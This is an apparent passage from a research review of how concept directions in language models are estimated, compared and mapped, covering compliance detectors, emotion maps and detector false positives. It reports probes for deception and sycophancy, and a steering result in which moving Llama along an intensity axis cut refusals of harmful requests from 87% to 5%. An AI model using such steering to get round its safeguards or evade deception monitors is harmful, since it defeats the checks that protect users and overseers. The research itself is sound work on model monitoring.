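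A by-product common to many concepts would pull all of their directions towards a single axis. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this in directions meant to detect violations of written rules. They computed a difference in means for each of 20 regulatory domains, including European data protection law, American health privacy law, rules on cryptocurrency and Reddit's content policy. Each example paired a rule with a scenario that either broke or followed it.

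In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the 20 directions had an effective dimension of 1.47, against 18.0 for random vectors. In two models with 8 billion parameters it was 3.5 and 3.2. For K directions of length 1, without centring, the effective dimension is

K / (1 + (K − 1)q)

where q is the average squared cosine between two different directions. A value of 1.47 would mean a typical cosine of about 0.8, and the two larger models would come out at about 0.5. The conversion is rough, since the same formula gives 19.8 rather than 18.0 for random directions in the small model's 2,048 dimensions.

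The directions were also nearly interchangeable as detectors. In the small model, a direction learned for one domain had an average AUROC of 0.952 on that domain and 0.943 on the others. A single direction learned from all the domains together reached 0.953. Sadhu and colleagues chose the best of 17 layers for each direction, so the baseline for these figures is higher than the usual 0.5. Random directions put through the same selection had an average AUROC of 0.714.

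Several tests count against the plausible idea that the 20 directions share a component that the network reuses to apply a rule to a case. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from every example and learned the directions again, the average AUROC went from 0.952 to 0.955. Substituting a rule from the wrong domain also made no difference. When they deleted the scenario and kept the rule, the average fell to 0.563.

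One benchmark was written so that no scenario can look like a violation by itself. In one example, a rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and a second rule swaps the two limits. One scenario describes a retail account with $2,500, and the other describes an institutional account with the same balance. Each scenario breaks one rule and complies with the other, so a detector has to combine the rule and the scenario. The compliance directions scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on 200 such sets. A language model that reasoned step by step about a sample of them reached 0.849, so the task is solvable.

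A general sense of "bad" explains more of the similarity. A direction learned from positive and negative film reviews, which have nothing to do with regulation, detected violations with an average AUROC of 0.914. It was the strongest of the simple baselines in 14 of the 20 domains. When Sadhu and colleagues built a direction from examples matched for badness and made it perpendicular to the model's refusal direction, the AUROC fell to 0.605, and the direction did worse than the random baseline in 19 domains.

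Style also affects the detector's verdicts. Adding one sentence in a compliant tone to the end of a text reversed the verdict on 72.4% of the violations the detector had caught. The detector reads only the last token, so the end of the text has an outsized influence.

Still, badness and style don't explain everything. After Sadhu and colleagues statistically removed the effects of vocabulary, sentiment, length and entropy from the scores, the AUROC was 0.771, against a random baseline of 0.587. The common axis seems to be partly general badness and partly the way this collection describes violations. A universal sense of "bad" should carry over to any data set about harm or wrongdoing, but directions learned only from seven safety data sets scored 0.784 at detecting violations in the 20 domains and 0.294 on a separate finance benchmark, far worse than chance.

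The overlap with refusal needs more caution. Sadhu and colleagues learned the refusal direction, which is associated with whether a model declines a request, without using any compliance examples. Its cosine with the compliance direction was 0.151 in the small model, which they report as 6.8 standard deviations from zero. That figure matches a baseline in which directions are spread evenly over all 2,048 dimensions. If the effective dimension of the relevant vectors were only 100, the standard deviation would be 0.10 and the same cosine would be unremarkable. Some overlap is likely, because the result recurs in the two larger models, with cosines of 0.119 and 0.09–0.13. But the overlap is small. At a cosine of 0.151, the refusal direction accounts for about 2% of the compliance direction's squared length.

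### The effect of the estimator

The method of learning a direction also affects the cosine. In the 200 texts above, suppose that random noise adds a standard deviation of 0.25 to the activations along every axis. Among the texts with A, B is present in three quarters, which adds a variance of 0.1875 along b, and the same holds among the texts without A. The Fisher direction divides each component of the difference in means by its variance:

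w_A = (1 / 0.0625, 0.5 / 0.25) = (16, 2)

The same calculation gives w_B = (2, 16), and the cosine between the two directions is about 0.25. The difference-in-means directions for the same texts had a cosine of 0.8.

The Fisher direction also lowers the cosine when the overlap is real, so whether the cosine drops is not a reliable test of whether the similarity came from the examples or the network. Suppose the network represents concepts A and B with directions a and b, whose cosine is c, and the two concepts occur independently in the examples. The difference in means then recovers a and b, so its cosine is also c. The Fisher direction for A tilts away from b to reduce the variation that B causes, and the direction for B tilts away from a. With little noise, the tilted directions have a cosine of −c, so two concepts with a cosine of 0.5 in the network would appear to be opposed.

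Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, show how much the estimator matters in practice. They compared five types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of three behaviours: deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief. Two types were differences in means and two were logistic regressions. One of each used only the last relevant token, while the other used the average over all relevant tokens. The fifth was a logistic regression that learned how much weight to give each token. Only pairs that treat the tokens in the same way isolate the effect of the estimator. Here are their AUROCs on data unlike the training examples:

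| Behaviour and test data | Tokens | Difference in means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, role-played scenarios | last | 0.669 | 0.554 |
| Deception, role-played scenarios | average | 0.654 | 0.706 |
| High stakes, real conversations | last | 0.687 | 0.686 |
| High stakes, real conversations | average | 0.737 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | last | 0.879 | 0.847 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | average | 0.802 | 0.825 |

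Logistic regression did better for all three behaviours when both estimators used the average. When both used the last token, it did worse for deception and sycophancy and about equally well for high stakes. So neither estimator is consistently closer to the "true" direction.

The steering results show that the directions themselves differ. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that adding it once closed the gap between the average honest and average deceptive activation. After this scaling, two identical directions would have the same effect. They then added each direction to the activations for an honest transcript and asked the model whether the assistant in it had been deceptive. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the answer shifted as far as it would for a deceptive transcript.

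Adding the difference-in-means direction at double strength gave 1.53, and subtracting it gave −0.23. For the direction found by logistic regression on the same examples and tokens, the values were 0.13 and 0.37, so subtracting the "deception" direction made the model more likely to report deception. Both directions had perfectly separated honest from deceptive examples on held-out data of the same kind (AUROC 1.000). With thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate a few hundred examples, so good detection does little to narrow the choice among them.

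The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the formula, because Bajwa and Poesio rescaled every dimension to equal variance before fitting the logistic regression but computed the difference in means on the original activations. Rescaling can itself change the direction. The results also come from a single model.

A smaller experiment shows that the way directions are learned can affect the cosines between them. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, trained an image network on handwritten digits and learned nine directions, each leading from another digit to 0. He learned them once with linear classifiers and once from pairs of activations on either side of the boundary between two digits. The cosines varied more among the boundary directions, where the direction from 7 to 0 was similar to the one from 9 to 0 but not to the one from 6 to 0. Walker suggests that the boundary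 directions capture more of the digits' meaning. But without an independent measure of how similarly the network represents these changes of digit, the experiment only establishes that the two methods can give different cosines for the same network and digits.

### Telling the causes apart

Elements would allow a clean test if the training images and the example images varied separately. Nicolson and colleagues measured two of the four combinations:

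| Network's training images | Examples: red and triangle independent | Examples: red and triangle always together |
|---|---|---|
| Red and triangle independent | No positive cosine | Not measured; a high cosine would come from the examples |
| Red and triangle always together | Not measured; a high cosine would come from the network | Close to the cosine of a concept with itself |

The lower left combination matters most for claims about how a network represents concepts. But a network trained only on red triangles has never seen a red square and may respond to one oddly.

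Few researchers can retrain a large language model to break a link between two concepts, but they can change the examples used to compute the directions. For lying and flattery, they could compute the difference in means between lies and honest replies twice, first using only flattering replies and then using only replies that don't flatter. Flattery cancels because it is equally common on both sides of each comparison. If the average of the two results no longer has a high cosine with a flattery direction computed in the same way, the original similarity came from co-occurrence in the examples. This test requires enough examples of all four combinations, including honest flattery and unflattering lies.

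Balancing the two concepts doesn't remove a by-product such as badness, because the lies may still sound worse than the honest replies in both groups. To test for a by-product, a researcher has to vary it separately from the concepts, for instance by adding rude or cruel honest replies to the comparison group. The benchmark with the two bank rules does this thoroughly, since every scenario appears once as a violation and once as compliant. If the cosine falls when badness no longer differs between the groups, badness was contributing to it.

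A cosine that persists after both changes is good evidence that the network's own directions overlap, provided no other by-product remains. Distinguishing reuse from co-occurrence in training requires a second network, trained on data in which the two concepts are independent. If the overlap also appears in that network, co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation. Co-occurrence can also encourage reuse, because a common component is more useful when the concepts often appear together.

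Showing that the network uses the common component requires an intervention. A researcher could remove the component from the activations and check whether the model gets worse at handling both lying and flattery, with random directions of the same size as a control. Neither a high cosine nor similar scores are enough to show this.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares probes built from 16 differently worded descriptions of deception by how closely their scores correlate. Within one group, the correlations were 0.84–0.97, which the paper interprets as a sign that the probes rely on a shared direction. But scores can correlate strongly even if the directions barely overlap. Suppose activations have a variance of 400 along one axis and 1 along all others. Two unit directions that each have a component of 0.3 along the high-variance axis, and are otherwise perpendicular, have a cosine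 similarity of only 0.09. Their scores have a correlation of 0.98, because that axis accounts for nearly all the variance in both.

For some pairs of concepts, no choice of examples can show whether a shared feature is part of both concepts or a by-product of how their directions were learned. Cruelty and betrayal both seem bad by definition, so a researcher who looks for betrayals that aren't bad at all may find none, or may find cases that people wouldn't call betrayal. Whether badness then counts as a contaminant or as part of the concept depends on what the direction is supposed to represent.

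## Do maps of concept similarity show how a model organises its concepts?

Researchers draw maps of concepts from the full table of cosines between concept directions, and often treat them as pictures of how a model organises its concepts. A shared sense of badness, which may contaminate a comparison of two concepts, may turn up as the main axis of a map of a thousand. The layouts are real in the sense that they recur in other models, but it is much harder to tell how far they reflect the model rather than the list of concepts or the wording of the examples.

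### From a table to a map

Suppose four emotion directions in a made-up model have these cosines:

| | Joy | Calm | Anger | Gloom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Calm | 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Anger | −0.3 | −0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Gloom | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

Clustering groups together concepts whose directions have high cosine similarity with each other. The simplest method links each concept to its nearest neighbour, which here gives two clusters, joy with calm and anger with gloom.

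Principal component analysis finds the axes that capture as much of the directions' squared length as possible. (It usually subtracts the average direction first, but this example skips that step.) On the first axis, joy and calm are at 0.76 and anger and gloom are at −0.76. On the second, which is at right angles to the first, joy and anger are at 0.52 and calm and gloom are at −0.52. Plotting both coordinates gives a rectangle with an emotion at each corner. The first axis captures 57.5% of the squared length and the second 27.5%, so the map leaves out 15%. A person has to name the axes by looking at which emotions lie at each end, and decides that the first is pleasantness and the second intensity, which psychologists call valence and arousal.

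Two models' directions can't go on one map directly, because their activations have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. Representational similarity analysis gets round this by comparing the tables. It lists the cosine of every pair of concepts in each model and correlates the lists:

| Pair | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, calm | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Anger, gloom | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
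| Joy, anger | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Calm, gloom | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Joy, gloom | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Calm, anger | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Model A is the one above. Its list has a correlation of 0.99 with model B's and 0.92 with model C's, even though model C has no intensity axis. One strong axis can therefore produce a high correlation between two models that differ in everything else.

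### Maps of emotions

Emotions are a popular test case because psychologists have collected human ratings to compare the maps with. The best-known study is *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion, and computed a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories. The first principal component of the 171 directions correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, and the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of intensity.

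Those two figures come from *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the analysis on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. It used the same 171 emotions with nine stories each, and had both models read two sets of stories, one written by each. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, using instead Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. It fitted weighted combinations of the principal components to ratings of those emotions.

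| Model and test | Correlation with pleasantness | Correlation with intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, first two components | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Apertus-8B, first two components, best layers | 0.72–0.76 | 0.17–0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, first two components, best layers | 0.79–0.83 | 0.21–0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, axes fitted to human ratings of 27 emotions | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fitted axes tested on 44,728 single words | 0.71 | 0.23 |

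Pleasantness is clearly a major axis in all of these models. The evidence for intensity is weaker. The 0.95 for Llama comes from axes fitted to only 27 emotions. In the more demanding test on single words, which used axes fitted to the model's own ratings, intensity had a correlation of 0.23, explaining about 5% of the variance. Sun and colleagues point out that intensity depends on context, which a single word lacks.

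The choice of stories affected the correlations for intensity more than the choice of model did. With Apertus's stories, the best correlations were 0.17 for Apertus and 0.21 for Gemma. With Gemma's stories, they were 0.45 and 0.41. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more cues to bodily arousal, but they haven't analysed the texts. A researcher who had only Apertus's stories could have concluded that neither model organises emotions by intensity.

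The meaning of a map's first axis may also depend on the layer. When Gemma processed Apertus's stories, the correlation between the first component and pleasantness peaked in the first half of the network and fell almost to zero by layer 18. But when van der Ben and colleagues compared the overall arrangement of the 171 emotions across layers, using a method related to representational similarity analysis, they found that it changed only gradually. The emotions could keep roughly the same distances from one another while a different contrast became the largest, so the first axis may change its meaning even when the table hardly changes.

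Even the shape of the map is in dispute. Sun and colleagues reported that the emotions form a circle, as in a classic psychological model. They measured circularity as the points' average distance from the centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score 2.83, and only Llama scored clearly higher, at 4.08. Qwen3-8B scored 3.13 and Qwen3-14B scored 2.76.

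Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used the same Reddit collection and found that the emotions formed a V, with neutral at the bottom, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. They trained a classifier to tell each pair of emotions apart and treated its accuracy as the distance between them. They then made the map using multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the distances between them match the measured ones. They rotated and resized each map to fit human ratings as closely as possible, and compared its fit with that of maps with shuffled emotion labels. The real map fitted significantly better in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 layers of LLaMA-3-70B.

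A two-dimensional map can match the ratings and still leave out most of the information in the table of distances between concepts. Choi and Weber mapped 20 emotions in Gemma-2-9B and found an effective dimension of about 17, out of a possible 19. The classifiers distinguished most pairs of emotions with more than 90% accuracy, so nearly all the distances were about the same, and a two-dimensional map can't show 20 equidistant points. Pleasantness and intensity were small departures from that even spacing.

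### A map of 1,036 contrasts

Scherbakov and colleagues built by far the largest of these tables, computing a difference in means for each of 1,036 contrasts in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b. The contrasts fall into 148 classes, such as trust and betrayal, sycophancy, code correctness and styles of humour. Each contrast has 2,000 matched stories, in five languages and ten genres, from diaries to news reports.

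To find families, they took both ends of each contrast as separate points, linked points that were among each other's nearest neighbours, and searched for densely linked groups. Qwen yielded 25 groups, and they named 15 of them. These are five of the named families, with the average cosine between members:

| Family | Members | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and compromise | 29 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
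| Getting it right | 29 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Honesty and owning up | 42 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Hiding and deflecting | 45 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Creativity and imagination | 63 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Random sets of the same sizes averaged about 0.07. That comparison makes the Qwen result look stronger than it is, because the method selects groups with high cosines in Qwen and would find some even in meaningless data. The Llama and Gemma columns are better evidence, since the groups chosen in Qwen have cosines almost as high in those models. The families also combine concepts from different classes in the researchers' own scheme. For example, "Getting it right" groups correct code with conscientiousness and reliability.

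The nearest neighbours of "warmth versus coldness" in Qwen include "empathy versus indifference" at a cosine of 0.94, emotional availability at 0.89 and care at 0.85. From there the cosines fall gradually towards a median of 0.16, so families of concepts have no sharp borders. Scherbakov and colleagues show that every direction differs from its nearest neighbour by at least 2.4 times the sampling noise, so warmth and empathy are not two estimates of a single direction. But they differ less than two directions for the same concept usually do when the stories come from different writers, where the cosine is typically 0.87.

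In Qwen, the first principal component of the concept directions accounts for 23.8% of their squared length and runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Scherbakov and colleagues labelled the next five "order and boundaries", "authenticity", "self-expansion", "epistemic humility" and "traditionalism". The first six components together account for 64%, but it takes 46 to reach 90%. To check the first component against outside data, they computed a direction from five-star and one-star Amazon reviews. Its cosine with the average of the 1,036 concept directions, which closely follows the first component, was about 0.3. That is high compared with random directions, but it means that only about 9% of the review direction's squared length lies along the average.

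The pleasantness axis is prominent partly because many of the chosen contrasts compare good conduct with bad. A thousand contrasts from chemistry or cooking would presumably have produced a different first axis in the same model.

The three models agree closely. For each contrast, Scherbakov and colleagues ranked the other 1,035 by cosine similarity and correlated the rankings between models. The median correlation was 0.987. It was lowest for procedural contrasts, such as exact versus approximate solutions to a problem (0.868), and exceeded 0.994 for dispositions such as active listening. They conclude that any one of the three models can stand in for the others on broad questions about neighbourhoods and clusters.

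Any two models with a similar pleasantness axis would have fairly similar tables. In Qwen, pleasantness has 23.8% of the squared length but accounts for about 58% of the squared cosines, because an axis's share of the summed squared cosines in a table is proportional to the square of its share of the squared length. The effective dimension of the Qwen directions is 10.3, so the squared shares add up to 1/10.3, or 0.097, of which pleasantness contributes 0.238², or 0.057. But the models agree on more than pleasantness, since each of the first six axes in Qwen matches its counterpart in Llama and Gemma, with correlations of 0.93–0.99 between the concepts' positions along them. Beyond the sixth, the axes are too similar in size to match reliably.

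A more serious limitation is that all three models read the same stories. If the stories about mediation and diplomacy happen to resemble each other, the two directions will be close in every model. The agreement shows that the map doesn't depend on which of these models reads the stories. Testing whether it depends on the stories themselves would require comparing tables built from stories by different writers, and the emotion studies suggest that at least some axes would change.

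### Right angles within a category

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), a follow-up to their work on the causal inner product, Park, Choe and colleagues predict that the direction for what a family of concepts has in common is perpendicular to the differences among its members. For example, the direction for "animal" should be perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "bird". The idea is appealing because moving from animals in general to birds shouldn't make something more or less of an animal.

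Unfortunately, averaging can produce this right angle without any help from meaning. Suppose a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and all the word vectors are random, with length 1 and at right angles to one another. Let A be the average of 20 animal words and B the average of the five among them that are birds. Then

A · A = 20 / 20² = 1/20

A · B = 5 / (20 × 5) = 1/20

A · (B − A) = 0

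The right angle is exact, and it would be exact for any other five words in place of the birds. This is why *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* could find the predicted geometry for random concepts. Park and colleagues use a more complex estimate than a plain average, but the control with random concepts matters for their estimate too.

A more informative test would be to split the words into two groups. If "animal" is a real category in the model, the average vector of ten animal words should have a high cosine with the average of the other ten. For random words, that cosine is about zero. A right angle between the category and the differences within it is evidence about the model only if the category passes this test.

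The 1,036 contrasts offer a similar case. For each one, Scherbakov and colleagues compared two directions in Qwen. The first is what both sides have in common, such as the theme of owning up to a mistake, measured from the average of all the stories. The second is the difference between the two sides, such as admitting the mistake versus hiding it. Their average cosine was 0.00, give or take 0.02, at every layer. This fits the prediction, but there is again a simpler explanation. If p and q are the two sides' positions relative to the overall average, the common part is (p + q)/2 and the difference is p − q, so

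(p + q) · (p − q) = |p|² − |q|²

which is zero whenever both sides are equally far from the overall average. Stories that share their set-up and characters probably are.

### Could word associations explain the map?

Words that appear near similar words tend to have similar meanings, and systems much simpler than language models can use this pattern. Static word vectors, an older technique, give each word a fixed list of numbers based on which words appear near it, so "sharp" has the same vector in "sharp pain" and "sharp suit". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of the evidence for rich internal representations such vectors can reproduce. He represented each text by the average of its words' vectors, ignoring word order.

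The stories that Claude wrote weren't available, so the test used a replication with 12 emotions and 709 stories by a Qwen model, written under the same ban on naming the emotion. Directions made from averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven on new topics with an average AUROC of 0.84–0.88. Using them to choose among all twelve emotions gave the right answer 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. Even a direction made without stories, from just the static vector for the emotion's name, gave an AUROC of 0.75–0.80. Stories about grief that avoid the word still mention funerals and empty chairs, and the vectors for those words lie near the vector for "grief".

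That experiment concerns detection. Another of his tests bears directly on similarities. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported a direction for pain in 25 open models and measured its cosine with directions for other unpleasant states. Barenholtz recomputed the cosines from their sentences using three sets of static vectors:

| Pain compared with | What the directions subtract | Static word vectors | Language models, average |
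|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | the same neutral sentences | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Fear | the same mixed control sentences | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Negative emotion | the same neutral sentences | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Negative emotion | the same mixed control sentences | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Sadness | mixed controls for pain, neutral for sadness | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.38 |

Changing what is subtracted moves the cosine between pain and fear from nearly 0.6 to nearly 0, and the shift is about the same size in both kinds of system. For fear and negative emotion, a technique that can't interpret sentences produces almost the same similarities as a large language model. Only sadness shows a clear difference.

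Word counts also separate the two sides well on the 1,036 contrasts. Using 200 English stories for each side, Scherbakov and colleagues scored unseen stories by how often words and word pairs typical of one side or the other appeared in them. "Sorry", for example, appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. The median AUROC was 0.986, and it was still 0.984 without the 107 most common function words. The AUROC was lower where both sides use similar words, at 0.834 for truthfulness versus lying and 0.719 for egoism versus altruism.

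The sceptical case is strong. The directions come from texts with distinctive vocabularies, the vocabularies of related concepts overlap, and every language model has learned which words tend to occur together. These facts alone would produce families of related concepts, a leading pleasantness axis and close agreement between models given the same stories, even if the models had no abstract representation of honesty or warmth.

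However, stories that differ in meaning have to differ in some of their words, so an AUROC of 0.986 for word counts doesn't show that the model's directions contain nothing else. A model may well organise its concepts by word association, in which case the map would be an accurate but less impressive picture of the model. Barenholtz treats static vectors as a baseline that a claim about representation has to beat, and says his results don't show that language models lack such representations.

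His work on real maps suggests where static vectors and a language model might differ. Researchers had found that they could read a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations on the place's name. Using a static vector for each place's Wikipedia entry, he could account for 79% of the variance in both coordinates, compared with 89–90% for Llama-2-7B. The median error was 2,448 km for the static vectors and 758 km for Llama. Much of the information in both is about which country a place is in, and Llama is somewhat better at ordering places within a country.

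By analogy, sorting concepts into pleasant and unpleasant is the easy part of a concept map, and we learn more about the model from how concepts are arranged within a family. One could correlate two models' cosines among only the 67 concepts in the "warmth and care" family, where nearly all are pleasant. One could also build the whole table from static vectors, such as those in a language model's embedding layer. If that table matched the one from the middle layers, the model's processing of the stories would contribute little to the map.

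### What the replies establish

The most direct response to the word-count result is to remove the distinctive words and recompute the directions. Scherbakov and colleagues did this in Qwen for ten contrasts, replacing every occurrence of each side's 30 most distinctive English words with a bland noun such as "thing" or "place". Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of 0.94–0.98 with the originals. The other two were "universalism" at 0.91 and "utilitarian push" at 0.78. When they replaced 60 other words as a control, every cosine was 0.98 or above.

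So most of these directions don't depend on a few dozen telltale words. They could still depend on the hundreds of weaker cues that remain, and repeating the word-count test on the masked stories would show how much those cues could account for. The more important gap for the map is that each masked direction was compared only with its own original. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees. If two directions start 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, and masking turns each by 18 degrees, they could end up anywhere from 24 to 96 degrees apart, with a cosine between 0.92 and −0.11. Independent random turns would leave the cosine at about 0.45. The extremes are unlikely, but related concepts often share vocabulary, so masking could well turn their directions in related ways. Masking all the stories, rebuilding the table and comparing it with the original would show whether the similarities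 between concepts change.

Transfer between languages is better evidence against the sceptic's view. When Scherbakov and colleagues left out one of the five languages, the direction learned from the other four had a median cosine of about 0.95 with the direction from the omitted language. It separated that language's stories with a median AUROC of at least 0.997. This rules out an explanation based on the particular words in the stories, although associations between words could still play a part, because a multilingual model may give translations similar vectors. This test also covers only one direction at a time. Comparing a similarity table built only from Mandarin stories with one built only from English stories would extend it to the similarities between concepts.

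Steering tests whether a direction affects what a model writes. Scherbakov and colleagues steered each model with each direction while it answered neutral prompts, and had another model rate how well the answer expressed the concept, whether it stayed on topic and whether it was fluent. At the best setting, each model's average combined rating was between 1.18 and 1.27 on a scale from 0 to 2. The directions do influence what the models write, including their vocabulary. In a test of 20 contrasts in Qwen, the share of words typical of the concept rose from 1.87% to 3.99% at the strongest setting. But the contrasts with the largest rises didn't always get the best ratings; the correlation was 0.36.

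Showing that the model treats warmth and empathy as related requires cross-steering, which means adding the warmth direction and measuring how much more empathy the answers express. Steering successfully with each direction separately isn't enough. Empathy has to be measured in the answers because the activation's score on the empathy direction will rise by the amount added times the cosine, whether or not this affects what the model writes. If the effects on the answers followed the cosines across many pairs of concepts, the table would describe something about the model's behaviour.

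Sun and colleagues come closest to such a test, because they steered along the axes of their map. Moving Llama up the intensity axis cut its refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark from 87% to 5%, and moving it down raised refusals on a set of mostly harmless requests from 8% to 86%. The same axis also changed how often the model agreed with users' mistaken views, while random directions had no systematic effect on either behaviour. An axis that many emotion directions share can therefore have effects beyond emotion. According to Sun and colleagues, this happens because words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "can't", lie in a different region of the map from words typical of compliance, such as "sure", so moving along the axis makes one set more likely than the other.

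Their results also show that perpendicular axes on a map aren't necessarily independent in practice. They constructed the pleasantness and intensity axes to be perpendicular, and steering towards higher intensity left pleasantness almost unchanged. But steering towards pleasantness raised intensity by 0.49 on a five-point scale, and steering towards unpleasantness raised it by 0.22. Strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant language both tend to be intense, and a cosine of zero can't represent intensity rising in both directions.

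## How does overlap between concepts produce false positives?

Concept detectors can fire on things that often appear alongside their concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows images that wrongly triggered linear detectors in an image network. A detector for "building" seemed to respond to sky, and one for "car" to roads and buildings. This overlap produces a false positive when the accompanying concept raises the detector's score to the threshold.

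### The additive score model

Take the weighted sum from the linear representation hypothesis, measure the activation from the average on neutral text, and add noise:

h = x_A a + x_B b + x_C c + … + noise

As before, a, b and c are the network's own directions, each of length 1, and each x is the strength of one concept. A detector with direction u, also of length 1, gives the score

h · u = x_A (a · u) + x_B (b · u) + x_C (c · u) + … + noise along u

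Since all these vectors have length 1, each dot product is a cosine. If the detector for A points exactly along A's own feature, so that u = a, the score becomes

x_A + x_B cos(a, b) + x_C cos(a, c) + … + noise

The detector's score is the strength of its own concept, plus the strength of each other concept times that concept's cosine similarity with the detector, plus noise.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real model. Every concept has a strength of 5 when it is present and 0 when it isn't, and the noise in the score has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false positive rate of 1% on neutral text, and the detector catches 99.6% of texts that contain its concept. This is how often it fires on texts that contain only a neighbour concept:

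| Cosine between neighbour and detector | Average score | Detector fires on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 95% |

At a cosine of 0.4, the neighbour adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 to the score. The noise then needs to be only 0.33, rather than 2.33, for the score to reach the threshold, and it is at least that high in 37% of texts. A neighbour with twice the strength and half the cosine would have the same effect.

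The AUROC barely reflects this problem. At a cosine of 0.4, texts with the target concept score 5 on average and texts with only the neighbour score 2, so a random text with the target scores higher than a random text with only the neighbour 98% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.98. The detector still raises a false alarm on more than a third of the texts with only the neighbour.

Negative cosines cause misses instead of false alarms. If the neighbour has a cosine of −0.4 with the detector, a text containing both concepts scores 5 − 2 = 3 on average, and the detector catches 75% of such texts instead of 99.6%.

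### The effect on precision

A false positive rate of 37% on texts that contain a neighbour can roughly halve a detector's precision, even when such texts are uncommon. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts contain the target concept. If none of the others contains a neighbour, the detector catches nearly all 100 and also fires on about 99 of the other 9,900, so its precision is about 50%. Now suppose that 5% of those 9,900 texts, or 495, contain a neighbour at a cosine of 0.4. The detector fires on about 184 of these and on about 94 of the remaining 9,405. These 278 false positives reduce its precision to about 26%.

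The neighbouring concept appears in one text in twenty but accounts for two thirds of the false positives. Across all texts without the target concept, the false positive rate has risen only from 1% to 2.8%. Someone testing the detector on a general sample could easily attribute this increase to a slightly low threshold and miss that nearly all of it comes from one concept.

### Many weak overlaps

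Most texts contain many concepts, but in high dimensions their small overlaps with a detector's direction need not cause many false positives. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of 1/64, so a random concept of strength 5 typically moves the score up or down by about 0.08. Fifty such contributions partly cancel, and together they increase the score's variance from 1 to about 1.31. This raises the false positive rate from 1% to only about 2%. A single neighbouring concept at a cosine of 0.4 raises the rate far more than fifty random ones.

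The cancellation depends on the signs being random. If all fifty cosines were +1/64, the contributions would add up to 3.9, and the detector would fire on 94% of the texts. A by-product that many directions share, such as general badness, could make the cosines mostly positive. Even with random signs, overlap can cause many false positives if the directions use only a few of the available dimensions. With an effective dimension of 100, fifty random overlaps would raise the false positive rate to 26%.

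These rates assume that the texts used to set the threshold contain none of the fifty concepts. If those texts contain a similar mixture of concepts, the threshold already allows for the extra variation, but the detector catches fewer texts with the target concept.

### The cosine between two detectors is the wrong quantity

In the additive model, A's detector responds to B according to b · u_A, the cosine between B's feature and A's detector. This response doesn't depend on B's detector, so the highest cosines between finished detectors don't necessarily show which ones will fire on each other's concepts.

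The difference can be large. Let the two features be a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. They stay the same in every row of this table, and only the detectors change:

| A's detector | B's detector | Cosine between detectors | A's detector fires on texts with only B | B's detector fires on texts with only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 75% | 75% |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 1% | 1% |
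| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 75% | 1% |
| (0.95, −0.32) | (0.32, 0.95) | 0 | 23% | 23% |

In the second row, each detector is perpendicular to the other concept's feature, so neither responds to the other concept, even though the cosine between the detectors is −0.6. This separation also makes each detector respond slightly less to its own concept. In the third row, the detectors are perpendicular to each other, but A's detector still fires on three quarters of the texts that contain only B. The detectors in the last row are also perpendicular to each other, but the false response is split evenly between them.

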